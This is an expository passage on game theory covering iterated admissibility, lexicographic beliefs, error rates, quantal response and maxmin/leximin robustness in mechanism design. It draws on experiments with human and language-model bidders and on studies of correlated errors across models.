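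Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, drop continuity instead. For every finite game, they construct a complete, discontinuous type structure in which common assumption of rationality is possible. They also prove that in any complete structure where common assumption of rationality is possible, it leads to exactly the iteratively admissible strategies.

Keisler and Lee found two structures that generate the same beliefs at every level, although only one allows common assumption of rationality. This casts doubt on an early interpretation of the impossibility theorem, that complete continuous structures contain too many beliefs about beliefs. The two structures differ in which sets of types count as open, and therefore in how many parts of an event a player must consider before assuming it. Keisler and Lee call this the degree of caution. Their construction depends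 on the particular game, and they leave open whether one structure would work for every game with the same strategies.

Catonini and De Vito reduce the number of parts directly. Under their notion of *cautious belief*, an agent must give $E$ probability 1 in the first few distributions, and those distributions must cover every opponent strategy consistent with $E$. They needn't cover every open set of types, and nothing restricts the later distributions. Because there are finitely many strategies, the divisions eventually run out. Common cautious belief in cautious rationality therefore yields iterated admissibility in some structures that are both complete and continuous.

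However, completeness isn't sufficient for this result. Catonini and De Vito also construct a complete continuous structure in which no players satisfy their conditions. They need a structure that contains all the beliefs about beliefs found in any finite type structure, which completeness doesn't guarantee.

Cautious belief also changes what the players can know about each other's caution. In one of the examples, Bob gets 1 from C or R and 0 from L, whatever Ann does. Ann's payoffs are:

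| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 |

L is never rational for Bob, but all three of Ann's actions survive iterated admissibility. For D to be optimal, Ann must first consider C and R equally likely. Then, in the first distribution that includes L, she must give R more probability than C. But under assumption with disjoint supports, no rational way of playing R can appear that late in her list. R is always optimal for Bob, so he can play it irrationally only if he has ruled out something about Ann. Ann must therefore consider it possible that Bob isn't cautious. The relaxed version from Dekel et al. still requires incautious types, since linear combinations would keep C and R equally likely. Under cautious belief, the rational ways of playing R can reappear in later distributions with any weight, so D can survive even if the players are certain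 of each other's caution.

In earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, all a player knows is that the others meet a given standard of rationality, so everything consistent with that remains possible. This yields iterated admissibility without a complete type structure, but it doesn't answer Samuelson's worry, because at higher levels players rule out strategies that justified their choices at lower ones. Halpern and Pass's *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* addresses the worry first with an LPS, then by replacing its ranked beliefs with ordinary probabilities and using approximate versions of belief and of "all I know".

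Suppose Bob assigns ordinary probabilities in the entry game: 0.9 to Out, 0.09 to In-X and 0.01 to In-Y. X is then better for him by $0.09-3(0.01)=0.06$, so he follows iterated admissibility without ruling anything out. But this conclusion depends on his considering In-X more than three times as likely as In-Y, and other payoffs would require a different ratio.

### Reasoning after a surprise

In a game played in stages, an agent may see its opponent do something it thought a rational player would avoid. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, uses infinitesimal probabilities to extend cautious belief to such games. A player must start with a cautious belief about each level of the opponent's reasoning and keep each belief until an observation contradicts it. If the evidence refutes the highest level, the belief about the next-highest level still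 applies.

De Vito shows that this procedure, *prudent rationalizability*, selects the same strategies as iterated admissibility in each round. It follows the best rationalization principle, under which a player credits others with the most sophisticated reasoning that fits their past behaviour. For example, if Bob expected Ann to stay out and sees her go in, he concludes that she wants to match on X. The procedure still lacks a full account of the beliefs that would justify it.

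The principle is risky when people go in by accident. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the Anns who go in play Y. Bob gets $1-q$ on average from X and $3q$ from Y, so he should choose Y if $q$ is more than a quarter. In that case, assuming that every Ann who goes in has a good reason would lead him to choose X and earn less on average.

### Weaker and different procedures

*Permissibility* uses weak dominance once and strict dominance from then on. In the entry game it deletes In-Y and then stops, because X and Y give Bob the same payoff against Out, so Y isn't strictly dominated. Out, In-X, X and Y all survive. Börgers derived this procedure from approximate common knowledge. In terms of lists, each player's primary belief must give probability 1 to the others being rational, but the player may rank their errors in any order. For example, Bob may expect Out and consider In-Y the next most likely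 action.

Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg defended this restraint in 1990 by considering players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Ann likes In-Y best, for reasons Bob can't see. Otherwise she expects Y and stays out. Y then earns Bob 0.003 more than X on average. If the chance is one in a million, the gain is smaller, but Y is still his best choice. A tiny doubt about Ann's payoffs therefore invalidates the second round of weak dominance. Strict dominance still holds under such doubts because the dominating strategy does better in every case, by a margin that a small enough change in probabilities can't cancel.

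*Proper rationalizability* ranks worse errors later, as proper equilibrium does, but doesn't require the players to be in equilibrium. In the entry game, if Ann expects Y, she gets 2 from Out, 1 from In-Y and 0 from In-X. If Bob thinks she expects Y, he must rank In-Y ahead of In-X, so he plays Y. If he thinks she expects X, he plays X. Proper rationalizability therefore keeps the same four strategies as permissibility.

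The comparison reverses for the choice between fallbacks A and B, where proper rationalizability is more restrictive than iterated admissibility. Both Delay and Block are strictly dominated for the other agent, so permissibility and iterated admissibility delete them together and keep both fallbacks. Proper rationalizability keeps only A, as proper equilibrium does. Iterated admissibility depends on whether an action could be part of a sensible plan, while proper rationalizability depends on how much payoff a player loses by taking it. The agent can't learn from either concept how often the action occurs.

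In 2019, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper proposed *comprehensive rationalizability*, which is based on another form of common cautious belief in rationality. It agrees with iterated admissibility in many economic applications, but in general neither procedure is a stricter version of the other.

### The order of deletion

Iterated admissibility deletes every weakly dominated strategy of every player in each round. Keisler and Lee note that other orders of deletion can give different results. The choice between Direct and Guarded shows this. Err is strictly dominated for the other agent, and Guarded weakly dominates Direct. If both Err and Direct are deleted in the first round, only Guarded and Comply remain. If Err is deleted first, Direct and Guarded tie against Comply, and no later round removes Direct. An agent that rules out the other agent's errors before comparing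 its own actions therefore loses its reason to prefer Guarded.

In other games, the order determines which of two outcomes survives. Here the first player chooses a row and the second a column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. Deleting only T makes R weakly dominate L for the second player, and the players end up with payoffs of 2 and 1. Deleting only B makes L weakly dominate R, and they end up with 1 each. Deleting both leaves the second player indifferent between L and R.

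Each one-sided order implicitly assumes that one of the first player's mistakes is likelier than the other. L is better for the second player if the first plays T by mistake, and R is better if the first plays B by mistake. Deleting T first treats B as the likelier mistake, although nothing in the game supports this. The standard procedure avoids the arbitrary choice by deleting both T and B, but then it can't settle the second player's choice between L and R, which depends on which mistake is likelier. Repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies doesn't have this problem in finite games, where every order leads to the same result.

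### How deeper reasoning weakens protection

In the entry game, Ann can delete In-Y without knowing anything about Bob, because Out gives her a payoff at least 1 higher whatever he does. Bob's deletion of Y in the next round is much less secure, because only Y protects him if Ann plays In-Y, and he deletes it trusting that she won't. Ann's deletion of Out then depends on Bob having trusted her, because Out is better for her than In-X if he plays Y more than a third of the time.

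The first round of deletion removes only strategies for which something else is at least as good against everything the opponent might do. Later rounds can remove strategies that do strictly better against the opponent's errors. An agent with an LPS keeps those errors in its list throughout, but by then they rank too low to affect its choice. Christian Ewerhart's theory, which Brandenburger and colleagues describe, derives the same strategies from players with the opposite attitude, who give an opponent's strategy probability zero unless they can prove that it is possible.

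The procedure responds little to this risk, as a small change in payoffs shows. Suppose staying out gives Ann 2.9 instead of 2. The same three rounds of deletion still leave her with In-X. But she now gains at most 0.1 by going in and loses 2.9 if Bob plays Y, so going in is better only if he plays Y less than one time in thirty. If 80 per cent of Bobs complete the reasoning and the rest choose at random, Bob plays Y 10 per cent of the time. In-X then gives Ann 2.7 on average, 0.2 less than staying out.

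An agent can limit this exposure by stopping the elimination earlier. Dale Stahl showed in 1995 that iterated admissibility corresponds to a list in which strategies eliminated in earlier rounds are infinitely less likely than those eliminated later or never. An agent can build such a list from as many rounds as it thinks its opponents can follow. If Ann assumes only that Bob is rational, she stops after two rounds. She still has both Out and In-X, because she hasn't assumed that Bob trusts her to avoid In-Y. To choose between them, she needs an estimate of how often he plays Y.

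## Errors that happen at a measurable rate

To choose well in the entry game, Ann needs to know how often Bob plays Y. A lexicographic probability system (LPS) doesn't include this frequency. It treats errors as infinitely unlikely, which leads to the right choice if they are rare enough. The payoffs determine how rare that is, and Ann needs evidence to judge whether Bob's errors are that rare.

### The break-even error rate

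Take the version of the first example in which the fallback lowers the payoff by 1:

| | Other agent complies | Other agent errs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 |
| Guarded | 9 | 6 |

As before, an agent that considers Err only to break ties chooses Direct, which is the better choice only if the other agent errs less than one time in seven. Now suppose Direct yields −1000 against Err instead of 0. Its vector becomes (10, −1000), but the agent still chooses it because Direct still has the higher first entry. At an error rate of 1 per cent, Direct now averages −0.1 and Guarded 8.97.

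Let $\Delta_1$ be what Direct gains over Guarded if no error occurs, and $\Delta_2$ what it loses if one does. At an error rate of $p$, the average advantage of Direct is $(1-p)\Delta_1-p\Delta_2$, which is positive when

$$p<\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}.$$

With the payoffs in the table, $\Delta_1$ is 1 and $\Delta_2$ is 6, so the threshold is 1/7. When Direct yields −1000 against Err, $\Delta_2$ is 1006 and the threshold falls to 1/1007. The LPS agent makes the same choice in both cases because it never compares $\Delta_1$ with $\Delta_2$. It switches from Guarded to Direct as soon as $\Delta_1$ exceeds zero, whereas the threshold rises gradually as $\Delta_1$ grows.

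If there are different kinds of error, $\Delta_2$ is the average loss per error. Suppose the agent loses 6 on each of 99 errors in 100 and 1,006 on the other one. The average loss is 16, so the threshold is 1/17, whereas it would be 1/7 if every error lost the agent 6.

The agent may also be unsure of the error rate. For a single decision, only the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, matters, because the expected payoff changes in proportion to $p$. Suppose the agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to a rate of one in ten thousand and 10 per cent to a rate of one in a hundred. The average is about 0.11 per cent, just above 1/1007, so the agent should choose Guarded even though it is fairly confident that errors are rare enough for Direct.

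The agent can safely use the lexicographic ranking instead of estimating the error rate if it can justify an upper limit on that rate that is below the threshold. It needs no limit if the actions are exactly tied when nobody errs, or if the action that does better without errors does no worse with them. In all other cases, the agent needs an explicit estimate of the error rate.

After $n$ independent encounters without an error, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. Justifying Direct therefore takes about 20 error-free encounters when the threshold is 1/7, and about 3,000 when it is 1/1007.

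### How often people choose dominated actions

Second-price auctions provide good data on weakly dominated choices. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the object at 25 should bid 25. Bidding 30 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 25 and 30, and then the bidder wins but pays more than 25. Bidding 20 changes it only if the highest rival bid is between 20 and 25, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding one's value is therefore optimal whatever the rivals bid, and it weakly dominates every other bid.

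Most people in the laboratory bid something other than their value. In an experiment that John Kagel and Dan Levin published in 1993, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 27 per cent were at it and 6 per cent were below. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected these results, along with those of other earlier experiments, in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*.

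*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) reports a larger experiment in which 144 students at Ohio State University bid for money prizes in fixed groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a second-price auction. According to Shah and colleagues, about half of the play followed the dominant strategy and about 40 per cent was overbidding. The price differed from the one that correct bidding would have produced by an average of $8.04 in the first five rounds and $4.99 in the last five. Under correct play the winner could expect a profit of about $4, so even in the last five rounds the price error was larger, on average, than that profit.

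The other groups played an ascending-clock auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains and each bidder decides only whether to stay in. Correct play leads to the same result as in the sealed-bid auction, but here the price was off by $3.19 in the early rounds and $1.77 in the late ones. Li's explanation is that staying in while the price is below one's value is *obviously dominant*, meaning that at the point where the right strategy first differs from a wrong one, the worst result of the right one is at least as good as the best result of the wrong one. Bidding one's value in a sealed-bid auction is not obviously dominant, so the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each thing the rivals might do. The definition of weak dominance uses this comparison, which many people evidently don't make.

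Li found the same pattern in a simpler task. Four subjects ranked four money prizes, then took turns in an order set by lottery, each receiving the remaining prize they had ranked highest. Nobody can gain by ranking the prizes other than by value, yet 29 per cent of the lists contained errors. When subjects submitted lists, 36 per cent of games missed the correct outcome, compared with 7 per cent when they took turns picking from the remaining prizes. The most common error, swapping the top two prizes, accounted for 18 per cent of the wrong lists. If people erred at random, each of the 23 possible wrong orders would account for about 4 per cent.

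Systems that match applicants to schools or jobs raise the same issue. Under *deferred acceptance*, applicants submit rankings, each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected applicants move on to their next choice until nobody is rejected. A truthful ranking weakly dominates any other. Misreporting is hard to measure in the field because nobody can observe an applicant's true preferences (*An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, 2018), so experimenters assign preferences to their subjects. In one such experiment, only about 55 per cent of people reported truthfully. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino use this experiment as a benchmark in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026).

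A dominated choice can be reasonable by the chooser's own standards. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) describes applicants to Chilean colleges who leave out programmes that are unlikely to admit them, even when their lists have room. An applicant who is certain of rejection loses nothing by this. An agent that chooses Direct because it is certain the other will comply reasons the same way. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) proposes another explanation, that students deliberately misreport because they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Whatever the reason, an agent dealing with such people needs to know how often they make dominated choices.

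These rates run from 29 to 73 per cent. The tasks were unfamiliar and the stakes were small, so people may do better in settings they know well. But against opponents who err this often, the agent with a threshold of 1/7 should choose Guarded.

### Language models in the same games

Researchers have recently put language models through the same auctions and matching procedures. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid in groups of three, with values drawn evenly from 0 to 49. They deliberately chose models that still made enough mistakes to study. The table gives the average difference between bid and value:

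| Model | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock auction helps the models, as it helps people. In the sealed auction, the models tend to bid too low, while people tend to bid too high. In the comparison by Shah and colleagues, only 31 per cent of GPT-4o's sealed bids were within 2 per cent of its value for the item, and 81 per cent of the rest were too low. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers, was more than 2 per cent away from its value in only one of 87 bids.

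Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were also nearly perfect at first, with an average miss of 0.03 from the true value. Then the researchers reworded the rules without changing them, describing the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average miss rose from 0.12 to 2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to 8.7. In 145 of its written plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, in which the winner pays their own bid.

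The older models made a similar mistake without any rewording. They wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit. That makes sense if the winner pays their own bid, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o stated this intention at similar rates under three payment rules, in 66 per cent of its plans when the winner paid the highest bid, 68 per cent when the winner paid the second-highest and 60 per cent when the winner paid the third-highest.

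These errors don't fit the idea of a tremble well, because the models nearly always carried out their plans and the mistakes were in the plans themselves. When a plan named a sum, the bid matched it almost exactly. An agent that estimates the error rate from past encounters therefore can't assume that the rate will stay the same when the instructions change. Someone who had watched Claude Sonnet 5 bid under the standard wording would have had every reason to set the upper limit close to zero.

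Language models have shown high but uneven accuracy in matching experiments. Hoshino and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in markets with five applicants and five places, with 100 trials of each version. Under deferred acceptance, the models reported truthfully 95 per cent of the time on average in the two markets where the human benchmark was about 55 per cent. A small individual error rate can still affect many markets. If five applicants each misreport independently 5 per cent of the time, at least one misreports in 23 per cent of markets.

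The models did less well under *top trading cycles*, where applicants in effect trade their priorities. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy there too, but Gemini's rate of truth-telling was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Truth-telling also fell by almost four percentage points on average when the prompt described a labour market instead of school admissions, although the underlying problem was the same.

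### Whether costly errors are rarer

An agent without a measured error rate might try to infer the rate from how much an error hurts the agent that makes it. Proper equilibrium takes this to an extreme by making a more harmful error infinitely rarer than a less harmful one. Some evidence suggests that errors are rarer when they matter more. The Chilean applicants omit the programmes where an omission is least likely to matter, and *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* cites a finding that the selectivity of admission has a causal effect on dominated choices.

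The errors in second-price auctions also cost bidders little. Suppose there are three bidders, with values spread evenly between 0 and 49, and the other two bid truthfully. A bidder with a value of 25 earns about 2.17 on average by bidding 25. Bidding 10 per cent too low reduces this by about 0.06, and bidding 10 per cent too high by about 0.07. A wrong bid matters only when a rival's bid falls between it and the bidder's value, so bidders get little feedback to learn from.

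*Quantal response* is the standard model of errors that depend on cost but still have ordinary, positive probabilities. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built an equilibrium concept on it in 1995. In its usual form, an agent chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over all its actions and $\lambda$ measures how precisely it responds to payoffs. At $\lambda=0$ it chooses at random. As $\lambda$ grows, it chooses its best action more and more often. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent chooses this way and has correct beliefs about how often the others err.

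The agent from the earlier example gets 5 from complying, 4 from delaying and 1 from blocking. With $\lambda=1$, it complies 72 per cent of the time, delays 27 per cent and blocks 1.3 per cent. Delay is about 20 times as likely as Block. Because this ratio is finite, a high enough payoff against Block can outweigh a disadvantage against Delay. Fallback A yields 6 more than B against Delay, so B becomes the better choice once it yields more than about 120 against Block.

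Quantal response also has a surprising implication for weak dominance. Return to the original payoffs, where the fallback costs nothing and Guarded is better than Direct by $6p$ on average. Suppose the other agent gains 1 by complying, and both agents choose by the formula:

| Precision $\lambda$ | Other agent errs | First agent chooses Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 55% |
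| 10 | 0.0045% | 50% |

As both agents become more precise, the first agent chooses the weakly dominated action more often, until its choice is almost random. This happens because the other agent's errors disappear so quickly that the advantage of Guarded becomes too small for even a precise agent to notice. Nearly exact authors could keep choosing weakly dominated entrants in Glass's tournament for the same reason. An agent that never chooses a weakly dominated action should therefore not expect the same of others, even if they are very good at pursuing their own payoffs.

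The model is worse at predicting which errors people make. Shah and colleagues reject it for their auction data because it predicts roughly equal numbers of bids above and below value, while people mostly bid above. The cost of these errors can't explain the pattern, since bidding too high is slightly more expensive than bidding too low in the three-bidder example. The older language models mostly bid too low, which is cheaper, but their plans suggest that they did so out of a misplaced habit. Cost seems to influence how often people make a given kind of mistake, but the kind depends on how they misunderstand the game, which an agent needs observations to learn.

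In both theories, the relevant loss is also the other agent's, which may have little to do with the first agent's. An applicant who drops a hopeless programme loses almost nothing, but under deferred acceptance, as Zhu and colleagues note, one changed assignment can displace someone else. In the example where Direct yields −1000 against an error, suppose the other agent loses 5 by making the error. With $\lambda=1$, it still errs 0.67 per cent of the time, almost seven times the threshold of 1/1007. If it loses only 0.1, it errs about 48 per cent of the time.

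Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, warn that a policy that does well against rational agents may do badly against agents that are only infinitesimally irrational. To guard against this, they limit the average loss from errors instead of the error rate, allowing any behaviour in which no agent could gain more than a fixed amount on average by switching to another action. With a limit of 0.05, another agent could make an error that lowers its payoff by 5 once in a hundred encounters, or one that lowers it by 0.05 every time. The agent choosing the policy therefore does not have to estimate how often the others err, but it has to prepare for frequent errors when each one only slightly lowers the payoff of the agent making it.

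### Errors that several agents share

An agent that relies on several others must often guard against all of them failing at once. Suppose it relies on three agents, any one of which can prevent a harm by acting correctly, and each errs 1 per cent of the time. All three err once in a million encounters if their errors are independent, but once in a hundred if they always err together.

That factor of 10,000 can change which option is better. With the threshold at 1/1007, Direct is better than Guarded if the errors are independent, but worse by about 9 per encounter if they always coincide. If the three act identically in some fraction of encounters and independently in the rest, Guarded becomes better once that fraction exceeds about 10 per cent. The agent can't learn the fraction from the individual error rates, which are 1 per cent whatever the fraction is.

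Agents built on similar language models may well share errors, and several research groups have measured how often such models give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company. It also rose with the accuracy of each model, so better models make fewer errors but are more likely to make the same ones when both are wrong.

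*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how often models fail together. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. All fifteen were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions, or about one in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all fifteen would have been wrong on about one question in 33,000.

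Models may agree on a wrong answer because they resemble each other or because the question has a wrong option that would tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these two causes. It has each model answer every question five times, pairs the answers of two models, and measures how often both give the same wrong answer among the pairs where at least one is wrong. It then compares this rate with the agreement expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models converge on one wrong answer to that question. An agent deciding whether to add a fallback can ignore the difference, because the harm is the same in both cases. But if the agent can choose which models to rely on, picking models from different developers helps only to the extent that similarity between models causes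 the shared errors.

Asking a model the same question again does not necessarily reveal an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four models in a small comparison were wrong on six of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude shared a wrong answer, each repeated it with high consistency. The sample was too small to establish that they shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

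There is less direct evidence on shared errors in strategic settings than on test questions. The best comes from the auctions of Zhu and colleagues, where about 40 per cent of the written plans for sealed bids exactly duplicated another plan by the same model, given the same value and instructions. Duplicate plans always led to the same bid. Three copies of one model in the same position are therefore closer to one agent than to three.

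Shared errors also weaken the evidence that errors are rare. The figure of about 3,000 clean encounters holds only if each is an independent test. If an agent has instead met 3,000 copies of one model under one set of instructions, it has far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests would provide. Zhu and colleagues make this correction to their own data, treating the number of different values as a better guide to the sample size than the number of bids. After a change of wording like the one that misled Claude Sonnet 5, most of the 3,000 copies could make the same mistake at once.

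## Securing the worst case, then avoiding dominated actions

An agent with no usable estimate of the error rate can still compare worst cases. The maxmin rule picks the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff:

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{t}\,u(\sigma,t)$$

Here $\sigma$ may be a mixed strategy, and $u(\sigma,t)$ is its expected payoff against opponent strategy $t$.

Randomising can raise the guarantee. The agent in the earlier example has one fallback against delays and another against blocking. Each yields 6 against its own kind of error and 0 against the other. Either fallback alone guarantees only 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees 3 on average. At the error rates used earlier, 2 per cent delays and 18 per cent blocks, the coin toss averages 8.6, halfway between the averages for the right fallback and the wrong one.

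### When the worst cases tie

Maxmin looks at a single number for each strategy, so it can't separate strategies with the same guarantee. Suppose the opponent plays X, Y or Z:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three actions guarantee a payoff of 2, and nothing can guarantee more because every action yields 2 against X. Maxmin therefore permits A, although both B and C weakly dominate it. Adding admissibility removes A and every mixture that includes it, leaving B, C and the mixtures of the two.

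Leximin compares the worst payoffs, then the second-worst if those tie, and so on. From worst to best, B's payoffs are 2, 2, 5 and C's are 2, 3, 4, so C ranks higher. A mixture of the two does better than either. If the agent plays B with probability $q$ and C otherwise, it gets 2 against X, $3+2q$ against Y and $4-2q$ against Z. The smaller of the last two is highest when they are equal, at $q=1/4$. The leximin choice is to play B with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4, which gets 2 against X and 3.5 against Y or Z.

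None of this depends on how often the opponent plays Y or Z. If it plays Y 90 per cent of the time and Z the rest, B averages 4.7 and the leximin mixture averages 3.5. An agent that knew those frequencies would choose B and still be guaranteed at least 2.

### Ranked beliefs that start with the worst case

Kambhampati derives all three rules from lexicographic probability systems (LPSs), but he uses the lists differently from the agents in earlier sections. Their primary belief held what they expected to happen. His holds the cases in which the chosen strategy does worst. He defines three criteria, each stricter than the one before:

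| Criterion | Condition on the LPS | Equivalent rule with finitely many options | Choices in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | The primary belief covers only the strategy's worst cases | Maxmin | A, B, C and all mixtures |
| Perfectly robust | The same, plus full support | Maxmin and admissible | B, C and their mixtures |
| Properly robust | Full support, and a case with a lower payoff is infinitely more likely than one with a higher payoff | Leximin | One quarter B, three quarters C |

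In every row, the strategy must also be optimal under the LPS.

The link between robustness and maxmin has a short proof. If the primary belief assigns probability only to a strategy's worst cases, the strategy's first entry equals its guarantee. Any other strategy's first entry is an average of its payoffs, so it is at least that strategy's guarantee. If another strategy had a higher guarantee, its first entry would therefore be higher too, and the original strategy wouldn't be optimal. The other direction uses the minimax theorem, which provides a belief under which no strategy's expected payoff exceeds the highest guarantee.

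In the example, B has a higher payoff against Y than against Z, so the strictest criterion requires its LPS to rank Z ahead of Y. But C does better than B against Z, so B isn't optimal. C requires the reverse ranking, and it isn't optimal either, because B does better against Y. The leximin mixture has the same payoff against Y and Z, so they can share a level. Under the list (X; Y and Z equally likely), the mixture has the vector (2, 3.5), and nothing beats it.

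If there are infinitely many options, a perfectly robust strategy is still maxmin and admissible, and a properly robust one is still leximin optimal. Kambhampati proves the converses only for finite sets.

The conditions match those behind Nash, perfect and proper equilibrium in a fictitious game against an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. Such an opponent makes a worse mistake when the agent does better, so it makes sense to rank those cases later. Most other agents mean no harm, so the errors that hurt the agent most need not be their most common ones.

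### Selling to a buyer of unknown type

Kambhampati applies the criteria to a designer who sets the rules of a transaction without knowing what the participants want. In the simplest case, a seller offers a menu of qualities and prices to one buyer. Suppose quality $q$ costs the seller $q^2/2$, and a buyer of type 1, 2 or 3 values it at $q$, $2q$ or $3q$. The efficient qualities, which maximize the total gain, are then 1, 2 and 3.

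The seller can't observe the type, so each buyer must prefer the item meant for it. This creates a trade-off. Improving the item for type 2 makes it more tempting to type 3, and the seller must lower the price of type 3's item to compensate. Four menus show the effect on profit:

| Qualities for types 1, 2 and 3 | Profit from type 1 | From type 2 | From type 3 | Average if types are equally common |
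|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| None, 1, 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.67 |

The first three menus guarantee 0.5, the highest possible, so all three are robust. The menu with a single quality is weakly dominated. The menu with qualities 1, 1 and 3 is perfectly robust, because the seller may rank type 3 ahead of type 2 and degrade type 2's item to charge type 3 more. Proper robustness rules out that ranking because type 3 is the more profitable buyer. Only the efficient menu is properly robust, and Kambhampati proves this for any number of types.

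The properly robust menu's efficiency benefits buyers, but the seller was trying to protect its profit. If the three types are equally common, that menu earns 1 on average, while the last menu earns 1.67. The perfectly robust menu has the same guarantee as the properly robust one and earns 1.17, so only part of the difference comes from the guarantee. The rest comes from ranking buyers by how little they pay. The properly robust menu earns more than the perfectly robust one only if type 2 is more than twice as common as type 3.

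A designer can keep the guarantee and still use data for the remaining choice. In 2022 Piotr Dworczak and Alessandro Pavan proposed a two-step rule of this kind, in which the designer first secures the worst case and then optimises against its own conjecture. If the seller conjectured equal frequencies, it would choose qualities 1, 1 and 3.

### Auctions

The results are similar with several bidders and one object. A perfectly robust auction can still be wasteful when bidders have more than two possible values. In one of Kambhampati's examples, two bidders each value the object at 1, 2 or 3, and the seller keeps it half the time when both values are 2. This lowers revenue from 2 to 1 when both values are 2, but raises it from 2.5 to 2.75 when one value is 3 and the other is 2. Withholding the object therefore raises average revenue if pairs of 3 and 2 are more than four times as common as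 pairs of 2 and 2.

Every properly robust auction gives the object to a bidder with the highest value. It must also break ties evenly, except when the tied bidders have the highest possible value. As the gaps between possible values shrink, the version that always breaks ties evenly approaches a second-price auction. Kambhampati notes that an ascending clock can run the same auction, and that people bid more accurately with one.

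Misreporting can't break the designer's profit guarantee in these models. Profit depends on what participants report and pay, so a false report only moves the designer from one case the guarantee covers to another. The models exclude participants who refuse to take part or don't pay.

### Public goods

Proper robustness does badly when a firm sells a public good. Suppose each person values the good at 1 or 0, and it costs half a unit per person to build. Building it is worthwhile whenever more than half the people value it. The firm wants profit, must make honest reporting a dominant strategy, and can't charge anyone more than the good is worth to them.

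If the firm builds whenever a majority values the good, and all five people in a group value it, no single report affects the decision. Anyone could report 0 and still get the good, so the firm can't charge anybody. It loses the whole cost of 2.5, which makes this its worst case.

Any scheme that never loses money is robust, including never building, which is weakly dominated. Only one scheme is properly robust. It builds with a probability that rises with the number of people who value the good, so that each report makes a difference. Kambhampati calculates that probability for three group sizes:

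| People in the group | A bare majority values the good | Four in five value it | All but one value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 48% | 48% |
| 15 | 0.05% | 9.8% | 50% |
| 55 | Practically zero | 0.014% | 50% |

Building would be efficient in all these cases. He proves that for any fixed share of supporters below 100 per cent, the probability falls to zero exponentially as the group grows. Each additional person who doesn't value the good halves the upper bound on this probability in this example.

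The firm also does poorly under the properly robust scheme, which equalises profit across all the cases where building is worthwhile. With five people, the firm earns 0.08 in each of these cases. A scheme that builds only if all five value the good is perfectly robust, never loses money, and earns 2.5 when it builds. If each person independently values the good with probability 0.8, this scheme earns 0.82 on average, while the properly robust scheme earns 0.076. The firm loses more than nine tenths of its average profit under the stricter criterion, because that criterion ranks earning 0.08 in a rarer case above earning 2.5 in a common one.

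### Controllers that must meet a specification

Ties under maxmin take their most extreme form in *reactive synthesis*, where a program takes a specification of what must happen over time and constructs a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. A controller either meets its specification or fails, so this is maxmin with payoffs of 1 and 0. If no controller can succeed against every environment, all of them have a worst payoff of 0, and maxmin ranks a sensible controller no higher than one that does nothing.

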